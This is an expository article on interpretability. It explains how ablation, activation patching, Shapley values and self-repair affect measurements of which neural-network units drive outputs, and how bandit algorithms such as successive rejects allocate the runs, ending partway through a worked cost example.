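# Finding the units that drive a neural network's output by causal intervention and bandit search

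## A trained network as a system to experiment on

Causal intervention on a neural network is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a trained model produce its output. A researcher changes one part, runs the network again on the same input and measures how much the output changes. The methods belong to interpretability, the study of what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. The field is needed because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the subject.

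Much of the early work on image models relied on visualization. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of the patterns that activated different parts of an image classifier, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Such pictures show what activates a part, but finding out whether the network's answer depends on that part requires an experiment. Although each experiment is simple, a large network has so many parts that testing them all takes a great deal of computation, so some researchers let an algorithm choose which experiment to run next.

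### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, most layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, learned during training, that slides across the layer's input. At each position, it multiplies its weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a map of where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

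The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is e raised to the logit of k, divided by the sum of e raised to each class's logit. A class with a higher logit is more probable, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

A unit is any internal part of a network that an experimenter can change separately. It can be a single neuron, a whole filter or, in a language model, an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. The choice of unit is partly a convention. A filter's map holds many numbers, but most experiments on image classifiers treat the filter as one unit and change the whole map at once. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, on one image or a batch of images.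 The number of forward passes is the basic measure of how much computation an experiment needs.

### A causal graph that anyone can rerun

A structural causal model is the standard way to write down what causes what. It lists the variables of a system and gives, for each one, a function that computes its value from its direct causes. Arrows from causes to effects make up the causal graph. A neural network already has this form. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a small example in which an image X arrives from outside, a first layer computes H₁ = f₁(X), a second computes H₂ = f₂(H₁), and the output is Y = f₃(H₂). The arrows run from X to H₁ to H₂ to Y, and the program that runs the network contains every function in full. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model with seven billion parameters the same way, using the graph of its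 computation as its causal graph.

Unlike people who experiment on a trained network, people who study cells or economies usually have to infer the causal arrows from data. They cannot read off the functions that relate the variables, and they cannot rerun the same quarter with a different interest rate. *Identifying Best Interventions through Online Importance Sampling* (Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2017) tests one algorithm on proteins that interact inside single cells and on an image classifier. For the proteins, the researchers took a causal graph from earlier work as correct and fitted a statistical model to stand in for the cells, whereas they could run the classifier itself.

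A trained network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that an experimenter can record every unit and connection of an artificial network at once, under any condition, and can alter any of them. Neuroscientists cannot do that even for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons.

Rerunning a network also lets an experimenter measure the effect of a change on a single input, which most causal research can't do. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers have to compare different patients and average out their differences. An ordinary classifier is deterministic after training, so the same image with the same change always gives the same output. The experimenter can run an image with and without the change and subtract the outputs to get the exact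 effect for that image. Uncertainty arises only when the experimenter generalizes from a sample of images to images in general.

The causal graph describes the network, not the world. An experiment on a zebra classifier shows what its zebra score depends on, but nothing about zebras. McGrath and colleagues stress that they are not claiming that networks learn causal models of their training data. Even a complete graph is not an explanation. Lindsay points out that a neuroscientist with a poor explanation can suspect that some unrecorded brain region is responsible, but someone who studies an artificial network doesn't have that excuse, because they have all the facts and may still fail to find a compact account of how it works.

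### Interventions and what they move

A hard intervention, usually written do(Z = z), forces a variable Z inside the system to the value z and lets everything downstream recompute. In the graph, it cuts the arrows that lead into the variable and keeps the arrows that lead out. A soft intervention changes the variable's probability distribution given its causes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments of both types on image classifiers. Some clamped units to zero, and others added random noise to the units' activity, which amounts to a soft intervention. In a deterministic network, a soft intervention can also change the rule that computes a variable. Asiaee's example is to replace the computation of a group of units with a simpler one that still depends on the input.

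The most common experiment is ablation, a hard intervention that silences a unit by giving it an uninformative value, such as zero or its own average. The choice of value affects the result. In an invented example, a classifier with three classes processes a photograph and produces logits of 6.0 for zebra, 4.0 for horse and 3.0 for cow. The softmax turns these into a zebra probability of 84%. One filter responds to diagonal stripes. The experimenter holds that filter at its average value and runs the photograph through again. The zebra logit falls by 1.5 to 4.5, while horse and cow are unchanged. Zebra's lead over horse shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5, and its probability drops to 55%. The top label is still zebra, so the classifier's accuracy on this photograph has not changed.

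Each of these figures could serve as the output metric, the single number whose change the experimenter measures. They already give different results for one photograph, and over a whole dataset the choice of metric can determine whether a unit looks important. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) silenced a unit that responded to beds in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, here trained to sort photographs into 365 types of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With equal numbers of images per class, a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only about 0.06 points, so an experimenter who recorded only overall accuracy would have concluded that the bed unit did nothing.

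A general claim about a unit therefore needs a metric and a set of images. With M for the metric and Aᵢ for the activity of unit i, the effect of silencing the unit is the average over images x of

M(x) − M(x | do(Aᵢ = a)),

where a is the replacement value. A positive result means that the unit supported the output. Negative results occur too. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, who cut or weaken the connections that leave a unit and measure the change in the class scores, distinguish units that a class needs from distracting ones, whose removal raises the score for that class. Asiaee asks for more explicitness still: an evaluator should declare both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions behind an average, since a change in either one changes the claim.

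### Why activity is weak evidence

These experiments are needed because the active units are not necessarily the important ones. A unit can be strongly active on zebras and quiet on everything else without helping the network recognise zebras.

A unit whose activity correlates with a network's output may not affect that output. The image is a common cause of everything that happens in the network, so two things inside it can rise and fall together without either one affecting the other. A filter that responds to grass will be active on many zebra photographs, because zebras live on grassland, and its activity will correlate with the zebra class. If later layers give that filter almost no weight when they compute the zebra logit, silencing it will hardly change that logit. A unit that never stands out in the recordings can also affect the output, for example by holding down the score of a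 competing class. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains the distinction using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which treats association, intervention and counterfactuals as separate kinds of evidence. Observing which outputs tend to accompany a pattern of internal activity gives evidence of association, which does not settle what would happen if someone changed the pattern.

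Morcos and colleagues tested the intuition by giving each unit a selectivity index. The index is the difference between the unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most and its mean activity on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. It is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. They then silenced units one at a time and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so silencing more selective filters tended to do less damage.

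Zhou and colleagues found that whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance depends on the metric. They confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the loss of overall accuracy when a unit is ablated. But it was strongly related to the damage in the class that each ablation hurt most, with more selective units causing more damage. Together, these results suggest that a unit's activity can hint at which class it serves. Ablations were still needed to measure how much the network relies on the unit.

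Later work gives another reason for caution about relying on activity alone. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of an image model, the components that drive the classification diverge from the most active ones, and some of the most active features even count against the class. Activity carries the most information about the class in these layers, so this is where one would most expect observing activity to be enough.

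### The price of testing everything

If only intervention can show which units drive a network's output, the obvious plan is to intervene on every unit. Inception-v3 is a convolutional network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) count 17,216 filters before the layer that produces the logits, and they set aside 25,000 images to measure the effects of removing filters. Ablating each filter in turn and testing it on every image would require 17,216 × 25,000, or about 430 million, image runs. At an assumed speed of 1,000 images a second, this would take five days for one metric on one network, which is tedious but possible.

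Two filters may do the same job, so that silencing either one changes little but silencing both changes a lot. Ablating filters one at a time will not reveal this. Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of filters, and testing every pair on every image would take 3.7 trillion runs, or more than a century at the same speed. The number of possible subsets of filters has over 5,000 digits.

One could use fewer images, but the measurement would be less precise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives the sample size that guarantees a given margin of error for an average of numbers between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. Asiaee uses it to plan this sort of experiment. For a margin of ε with an error probability of δ, a sample of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) images is enough. Measuring the accuracy of a silenced network to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 images, while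 a margin of five points takes about 740. The bound is conservative, but the rougher measurement needs only a twenty-fifth as many images, and it may be enough for most filters. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing 20 random filters left the accuracy of Inception-v3 unchanged, while removing the 10 that their method ranked highest cut it from 74% to 38%. Using the same number of runs for every filter therefore devotes nearly all of them to filters that hardly matter.

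In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average, and the chooser learns only from the arms tried. The search for units that drive a network's output fits this description because each intervention can serve as an arm, and the result of each run on a randomly drawn image as a noisy reward. An algorithm can then drop clearly weak interventions after a few runs and use the remaining runs to compare those that are close.

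The idea came to neural networks from causal inference. Work on "causal bandits" in 2016 treated the choice of the best intervention in a known causal graph as a bandit problem. It used importance sampling, which reweights data from one intervention to inform estimates about another, but it kept the division of samples fixed. In 2017 Sen and colleagues made the procedure adaptive by dropping weak interventions in phases and dividing the samples anew each time. They demonstrated it on Inception-v3, but intervened on segments of the input image rather than on internal units. In 2020 Ghorbani and Zou used a bandit to search the network's internal filters. Exact measurement is harder still in the large models of 2026, because the computation it requires grows with the number of components times the number of prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few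 Exact Measurements*, also have to allocate limited measurements, but do so without a bandit. In a language model with 32 billion parameters, they measure about 1% of the neurons in a layer exactly and use the results to correct quick estimates for the rest. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) uses bandits to choose which units to test for removal, and reports less damage than a greedy search with a limited budget in several configurations but not in all.

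## What changing a unit measures

The measured effect of a unit depends on the value the experimenter substitutes for its activation, which other units are intact, and the output metric. Two experimenters can therefore report different effects for the same unit on the same images without either having made a mistake.

### What goes in the unit's place

Zero is the simplest replacement value because choosing it requires no data. The experiment then measures how the output changes when the unit passes nothing on. But zero is not necessarily a neutral input to the layers that follow. If a filter's activity stays close to 5 on every image, training will have adjusted the next layer to that value, and setting the filter to zero can disrupt the layer's output even though the filter carried no information about the image.

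Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suspected this problem when zero ablation gave them noisy results in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a line like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and their main output metric was Mary's logit minus John's. This task has become a standard test case, and much of the evidence below comes from it.

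Mean ablation replaces a unit's output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes whatever varies from input to input and preserves what stays the same. Ghorbani and Zou chose it for image filters because it keeps the average signal that the next layer receives. The experimenter must choose which inputs to average over. Every sentence in the name task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. A mean can also be a value that the unit never takes. If a filter outputs 0 on half the images and 10 on the rest, its mean is 5, which no image produces.

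Resample ablation replaces the unit's activity with its activity on another input, chosen at random. The replacement is therefore a value the unit actually produces, and the result shows how much the output depends on the unit's activity coming from the right input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument for this method, that zeros and means both take a network too far from activity it could actually have. But the copied value carries information about the input it came from, so individual results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts to reduce this noise.

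Adding random noise to a unit damages its signal without erasing it, which measures how precise the signal has to be. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a well-known experiment on factual recall in which slightly less noise would have let the model recover the right answer.

In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Overwriting a unit with its activity on "The Louvre is in" shows whether the unit responds to the landmark. Overwriting it with its activity on an Italian version of the first prompt shows whether it responds to the language. Patching preserves whatever the two prompts share, so a unit that responds only to the sentence being about a place has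 no effect in either experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, but it needs a well-matched pair of inputs, such as a photograph of a zebra and an edited copy without stripes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that suitable pairs may be impossible to construct for some tasks.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these values on a single scale. For example, a neuron might have a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The neuron's value on the statement being processed counts as +1, its value on the partner statement as −1, and the midpoint as 0. For the true statement, setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0 and removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, so the neuron indicates "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement.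 For the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Someone who zeroes a neuron without checking its usual values can't tell whether this removed, reversed or strengthened the signal.

### Why ablation is not removal

Truly removing a unit would require retraining the network without it. Ablation instead leaves all the other weights unchanged and puts the network into an unusual internal state. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) stress this difference when discussing their own experiments. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the state may even be one that no input could produce. Training does nothing to make the network's output sensible in such a state.

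Rushing and Nanda found a clear example in the normalization step of language models. Before producing logits, the model adds up the outputs of all its components and divides the sum by a measure of the sum's size. Silencing an attention head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other component's contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda tested a head in the last layer of one small model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resampling. No later component could compensate for another head in that layer, yet zeroing it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Judged by the output alone, the head would have seemed harmful.

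Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or can clash with the activity of the intact units. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the unit's activity with the constant that does the least harm. This optimal ablation uses the value a* that minimizes the average over inputs x of

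L( f(x | do(A = a)), f(x) ),

where f(x) is the intact network's prediction, A is the unit's activity, and the loss L measures how far the altered prediction is from the intact one.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. The expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under constant replacements, so it cannot be lower than the loss under the best constant. Any additional damage under zero, mean or resample ablation therefore comes from spoofing. Spoofing caused much of the damage in the name task, where optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation.

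The ranking of components also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from patching from sentences with the names changed. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the replacement value can change which circuit a search recovers from the same model.

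Optimal ablation takes too much computation for a search that tests thousands of combinations, because the experimenter has to find the constant by gradient descent, and the best constants change when other units are ablated too. It also measures the smallest damage that losing the unit's information could cause, so it is a good measure of how much that information matters but a poor predictor of what would happen if the unit were simply switched off.

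### Which output to measure

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than other metrics, because the effects of different components on logits mostly add together. Converting logits to probabilities distorts these effects. With two classes, raising the right answer's logit from 1 below the wrong answer's to 1 above it raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73%. The same increase of 2, from a lead of 4 to 6, raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. When measured by probability, a unit can therefore look important or negligible depending on how confident the network already was.

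Measuring accuracy can make filters look redundant when they are not. Suppose the correct class's lead would be −1.5 without three filters, each of which adds 1. With all three, the lead is 1.5. Removing any one reduces it to 0.5, so the answer stays right and accuracy does not change. The filters do not interact, since each adds 1 to the lead whether or not the others are present.

Logit differences can also mislead. A change that damages the network tends to bring all the logits closer together. If the network was favouring the wrong answer, this narrows the gap and looks like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits for the right and wrong answers separately. For classifiers with many classes, Shah and colleagues use the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. This difference is positive exactly when the classifier is right, and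 it still registers changes too small to alter the answer.

### Which other units are present

The effect of a unit also depends on which of the other units are working. Let N be the set of all n units, and let V(S) be the value of the output metric when the units in S are intact and all the others are ablated. The leave-one-out effect of unit i is

V(N) − V(N without i).

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the units to a fully ablated network one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of unit i is the average change in V at the moment when i joins. As a formula,

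φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / m(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and m(S) is the number of such sets that have the same size as S. Every size of set gets the same total weight.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by its properties. A unit that never changes the result in any set gets zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every set get the same value. If a metric is the sum of two others, each unit's Shapley value for it is the sum of the unit's values for those two, so one can compute the values image by image and average them. The values of all units add up to the difference in the metric between the intact network and the fully ablated one. The Shapley value is the only score with all four properties. Computing it exactly would take an exponential number of runs, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample of orders.

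Another option is to ablate random sets of units many times and fit a linear model to the results:

V(S) ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over the units i in S.

The regression fits the intercept b and the coefficients wᵢ by minimizing the squared error. Shah and colleagues use this regression to score the components of image classifiers. When the experimenter keeps or ablates each unit independently of the others, wᵢ equals the average output with unit i intact minus the average output with it ablated.

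These scores can differ even in a network with three units. Suppose the output is 1 if unit C is present and at least one of A and B is present, and 0 otherwise. A and B might both detect stripes, and C might pass on their result.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Linear fit, each unit kept with probability 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
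| Linear fit, each unit kept with probability 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Ablating A or B alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Ablating C brings the output to 0. The Shapley value averages each unit's effect over the six orders in which the units can join. A changes the output only in the order C, A, B, so its value is 1/6, and by symmetry B's is too. C changes the output in the four orders where it doesn't come first, so its value is 4/6.

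For the linear fit, let p be the probability of keeping a unit. If A is present, the output is 1 whenever C is present, so it is 1 with probability p. If A is absent, the output is 1 only when B and C are both present, so the probability is p². The coefficient of A is the difference, p − p². C changes the output whenever A or B is present, so its coefficient is 1 − (1 − p)². As p approaches 1, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects. Their averages over all values of p between 0 and 1 are the Shapley values.

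The right score depends on the purpose. The leave-one-out effect suits predicting what will happen when a single unit is switched off. It would be misleading as a guide to removing several units, because it scores A and B as equally dispensable, but removing both destroys the output.

The Shapley value is better for sharing out credit, since it gives both A and B some credit for work that either could do. But it doesn't predict the result of any particular experiment, and much of its weight falls on networks with most of their units missing, which may behave nothing like the intact one. It also doesn't show that A and B are substitutes, because a network in which A and B each independently added 1/6 to the output and C added 2/3 would have the same Shapley values.

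The regression coefficients are suited to predicting the effect of random ablations like those in the sample. In their three experiments on image classifiers, Shah and colleagues ablated 5% or 10% of the components at a time, which is close to the last row of the table. With p = 0.9, the linear model predicts an output of 0.83 when A and B are both absent, but the true output is 0. The regression allows this large error because A and B are both absent in only 1% of the samples.

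### Necessary and sufficient units

Removing one unit from an intact network tests whether the unit is necessary for the output. Restoring one unit's original activity in a run where the behaviour has broken down tests whether that is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising. Noising patches a value from a corrupted input into a run on the normal input, and denoising patches a value from the normal input into a run on the corrupted one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers both. It recommends noising for finding components that must stay intact to preserve a preference, and denoising for finding components that can reverse that preference on their own.

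The two experiments can give opposite results. If an output needs both of two units, noising finds both because corrupting either one breaks the output, while denoising finds neither because restoring one alone does nothing. The results reverse if either unit is enough. In the three-unit network, noising finds only C, and denoising from a fully ablated state finds nothing because the output needs C together with A or B. No test that changes one unit at a time will detect A, even though it is part of the mechanism, because its effect appears only when B is absent and C is present.

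Both arrangements occur in trained networks. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorted the connections in GPT-2's circuit for the name task into AND gates, OR gates and gates that add their inputs. The AND gates almost always combined inputs with different functions, and the OR gates usually linked functions in nearby layers.

Restoring a unit can also be sufficient to restore an answer even when that unit depends on others to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's original activity restores the answer, because that activity already contains the result of the earlier steps, but the neuron could not have computed it without the head.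 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats patching as strong evidence only alongside other tests, such as whether ablating the proposed circuit destroys the behaviour and whether the result holds on new examples.

### Backups and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found a case very like A and B in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copied the right name to the end of the sentence. Ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now supplied the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a larger loss for the same three heads, 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. When they ablated the eight backup heads as well, the loss was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

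Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that silences units at random and so favours networks with backup units. McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They ablated whole layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. For each ablation, they measured the layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed, and compared it with the changes in later layers' contributions. At middle layers, those changes made up for about 70% of the lost direct effect. Part of this came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the favoured answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

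Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete. The amount of repair for a given head varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attributed roughly 30% of the repair to the normalization effect described above and concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain the rest.

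Some apparent repair involves no backup. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later component that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 70% of the head's contribution is offset because the later component stops subtracting, not because another component takes over the head's role.

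Dose experiments by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that much self-repair is of this kind. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how the contributions of later units changed. The contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas those of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning they already opposed the signal before it was changed. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test were also counterweights.

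This is good evidence against the idea that models detect damage and respond to it. It is weaker evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has only one cause, because they selected the 81 units for having weights that linked them to words for true and false, and three of the ten heads in the name task did not fit. Normalization also explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their tests, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's. Under either account, ablating one unit can greatly understate its part in the intact computation, which is a problem for anyone ranking units.

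How much this distorts a ranking depends on how much the units differ in importance. Rushing and Nanda expect the most important heads to stand out even after partial repair, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Units near the cutoff may still end up on the wrong side of it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. For image classifiers, McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 study that removed whole layers from residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. The study found that layers often did not depend on one another.

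Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have identical activity, derivatives and ablation effects in the intact network, so better measurements of single units there can't tell them apart. Their method ablates each candidate in the intact network and again after removing a chosen set of units, then ranks candidates by how much the effect of ablation grows. On the name task, it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method works only for someone who already knows which units to remove.

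## Choosing the next intervention: the bandit formulation and its cost in samples

Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are both averages, so an experimenter can estimate either one from a random sample of runs. A bandit algorithm can divide those runs among the units. Each unit is an arm, each run on a random input is one pull of that arm, and the change in the output metric is the reward. The goal is to find the unit with the largest average effect (the best arm) or the top k units. Sen and colleagues set up their search this way, using the value of a variable downstream of the intervention as the reward.

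A trained network is deterministic, so all the noise comes from the experimenter's random choices. The experimenter chooses images at random to estimate a leave-one-out effect, and Ghorbani and Zou also randomly choose which other units to ablate when they estimate a Shapley value. *Adaptive Monte-Carlo Optimization* (Bagaria, Kamath and Tse, 2018) describes this kind of random sampling as a general method for estimating averages that would take too much computation to calculate exactly for every candidate.

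The ranking of units depends on whether the reward keeps the sign of the change in output. Suppose that ablating a filter raises the zebra logit on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the rest. Its average effect is zero, but it would rank highly if the reward were the absolute change. Both rewards are legitimate, but the signed reward measures a unit's net effect, while the absolute reward measures the size of its effect in either direction. Reversing the sign of the signed reward finds units that hurt the output.

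Most of the classic work on bandits concerns earning reward during the search, as in a medical trial where every patient given the worse drug is a loss. An experimenter who ablates a useless filter loses only that run, and only the final answer matters. This problem, called best-arm identification, requires more exploration. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010) point out in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm tuned to maximize reward tests the apparently worse options so rarely that its chance of a wrong final answer shrinks only as a power of the number of runs. With enough exploration, that chance shrinks exponentially.

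### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

There are two ways to decide when to stop. In the fixed-confidence setting, the experimenter chooses an acceptable probability of error, and the algorithm continues until it can guarantee an error probability no higher than that. In the fixed-budget setting, the experimenter chooses the number of runs, and the algorithm is designed to minimize the probability of error.

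Jamieson and Nowak describe elimination, the simplest fixed-confidence approach, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*. Every arm has an estimated mean and a margin of error that narrows with each run, which together give a confidence interval. The algorithm samples all remaining arms equally and drops an arm once the top of its interval falls below the bottom of the leader's. Another approach samples only the current leader and its strongest challenger at each step.

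The number of samples either needs depends on the gaps, where the gap Δᵢ of arm i is the difference between the best arm's mean and its own. Telling two arms apart takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the samples needed. The whole search takes roughly the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all the inferior arms, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations, however, an algorithm with the best possible scaling barely beat equal sampling because its constant factors were so large.

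A fixed budget is the harder setting in one respect, because an algorithm without advance information about the gaps needs, on some problems, about ln K times as many samples, where K is the number of arms. For 1,000 filters, this factor is about 7. Many researchers had assumed it was avoidable until Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) proved otherwise in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*.

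### Successive rejects

Audibert and colleagues proposed successive rejects, an algorithm for the fixed-budget setting that has no parameters to tune. It works in K − 1 phases. In each phase it samples all the remaining arms equally, then drops the one with the lowest average so far. It returns the arm that remains after the last phase.

The length of the phases is what makes it work. By the end of phase k, each survivor has had

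nₖ = (n − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k))

runs, rounded up, where n is the budget and L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. The number K + 1 − k is how many arms are still in play, so an arm's total is inversely proportional to the number of survivors. With four filters and a budget of 1,904 runs, the algorithm tests each filter on 300 images and drops the worst. It gives the other three 100 more images each and drops another, then gives the last two 200 more each and picks the winner.

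With many arms, this schedule uses a large share of the runs on the last few remaining. Out of 1,000 filters, the 500 that the algorithm drops first use about 10% of the runs in total, and the last ten use about 35%. The schedule has to allow for near-ties at any stage, because the number of arms close to the best is unknown at the start.

Audibert and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by

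H₂ = the maximum over i of i / Δ₍ᵢ₎²,

where Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest gap and the best arm counts as having the same gap as the runner-up. When i arms remain, the algorithm must have sampled each of them about 1/Δ₍ᵢ₎² times to recognize the worst, at a total cost of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎². H₂ is the cost of the most expensive stage. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that successive rejects returns the wrong arm is at most

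(K(K − 1)/2) · exp( −(n − K) / (L · H₂) ).

The bound's leading factor is large when there are many arms, so the bound is useless for small budgets. Past a certain budget, each additional L · H₂ runs shrinks the bound by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Audibert and colleagues showed that even an algorithm that knew all the arms' means, but not which mean belonged to which arm, would still need on the order of H₂ runs. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) still describes successive rejects as optimal, but only up to constant factors in the exponent. Those factors can be large; in Carpentier and Locatelli's lower bound, the constant is 400. These results show how the number of runs needed depends on the number of arms and the gaps, but they are a poor guide to the actual number.

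### The top k

An experimenter usually wants a list of important units rather than just one. Bubeck, Wang and Viswanathan (2012) adapted the method to this task in *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed Bandits*. An arm's gap is now its distance from the cutoff. For an arm in the top k, this is the distance down to arm k + 1, and for any other arm it is the distance up to arm k. At the end of each phase, the algorithm stops sampling the arm that appears furthest from the cutoff, accepting it if it is at the top and rejecting it if it is at the bottom.

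Accepting arms early turned out to be necessary. In simulations, plain successive rejects, stopped when k arms were left, often did worse than equal sampling. A likely reason is that it keeps testing obviously strong arms to the end instead of using those runs on arms near the cutoff.

### What a thousand filters cost

Suppose a layer has 1,000 filters. Ablating the strongest lowers the output metric by 0.10 on average, ablating any of the next nine lowers it by 0.05, and ablating any of the other 990 has no effect on average. Each run returns a number in a range of width 1, such as the probability of the correct class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for that range. The experimenter wants to find the strongest filter with at most a 5% chance of error.

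The smallest gap is 0.05. If every estimate is within half of that, 0.025, the strongest filter must come out on top. By Hoeffding's inequality and an equal split of the 5% among 1,000 filters, this takes

n = 8 × 0.25 × ln(40,000) / 0.05² ≈ 8,480

runs per filter, or 8.5 million in all. Here 0.25 is the noise variance, and 40,000 is 2 × 1,000 / 0.05.

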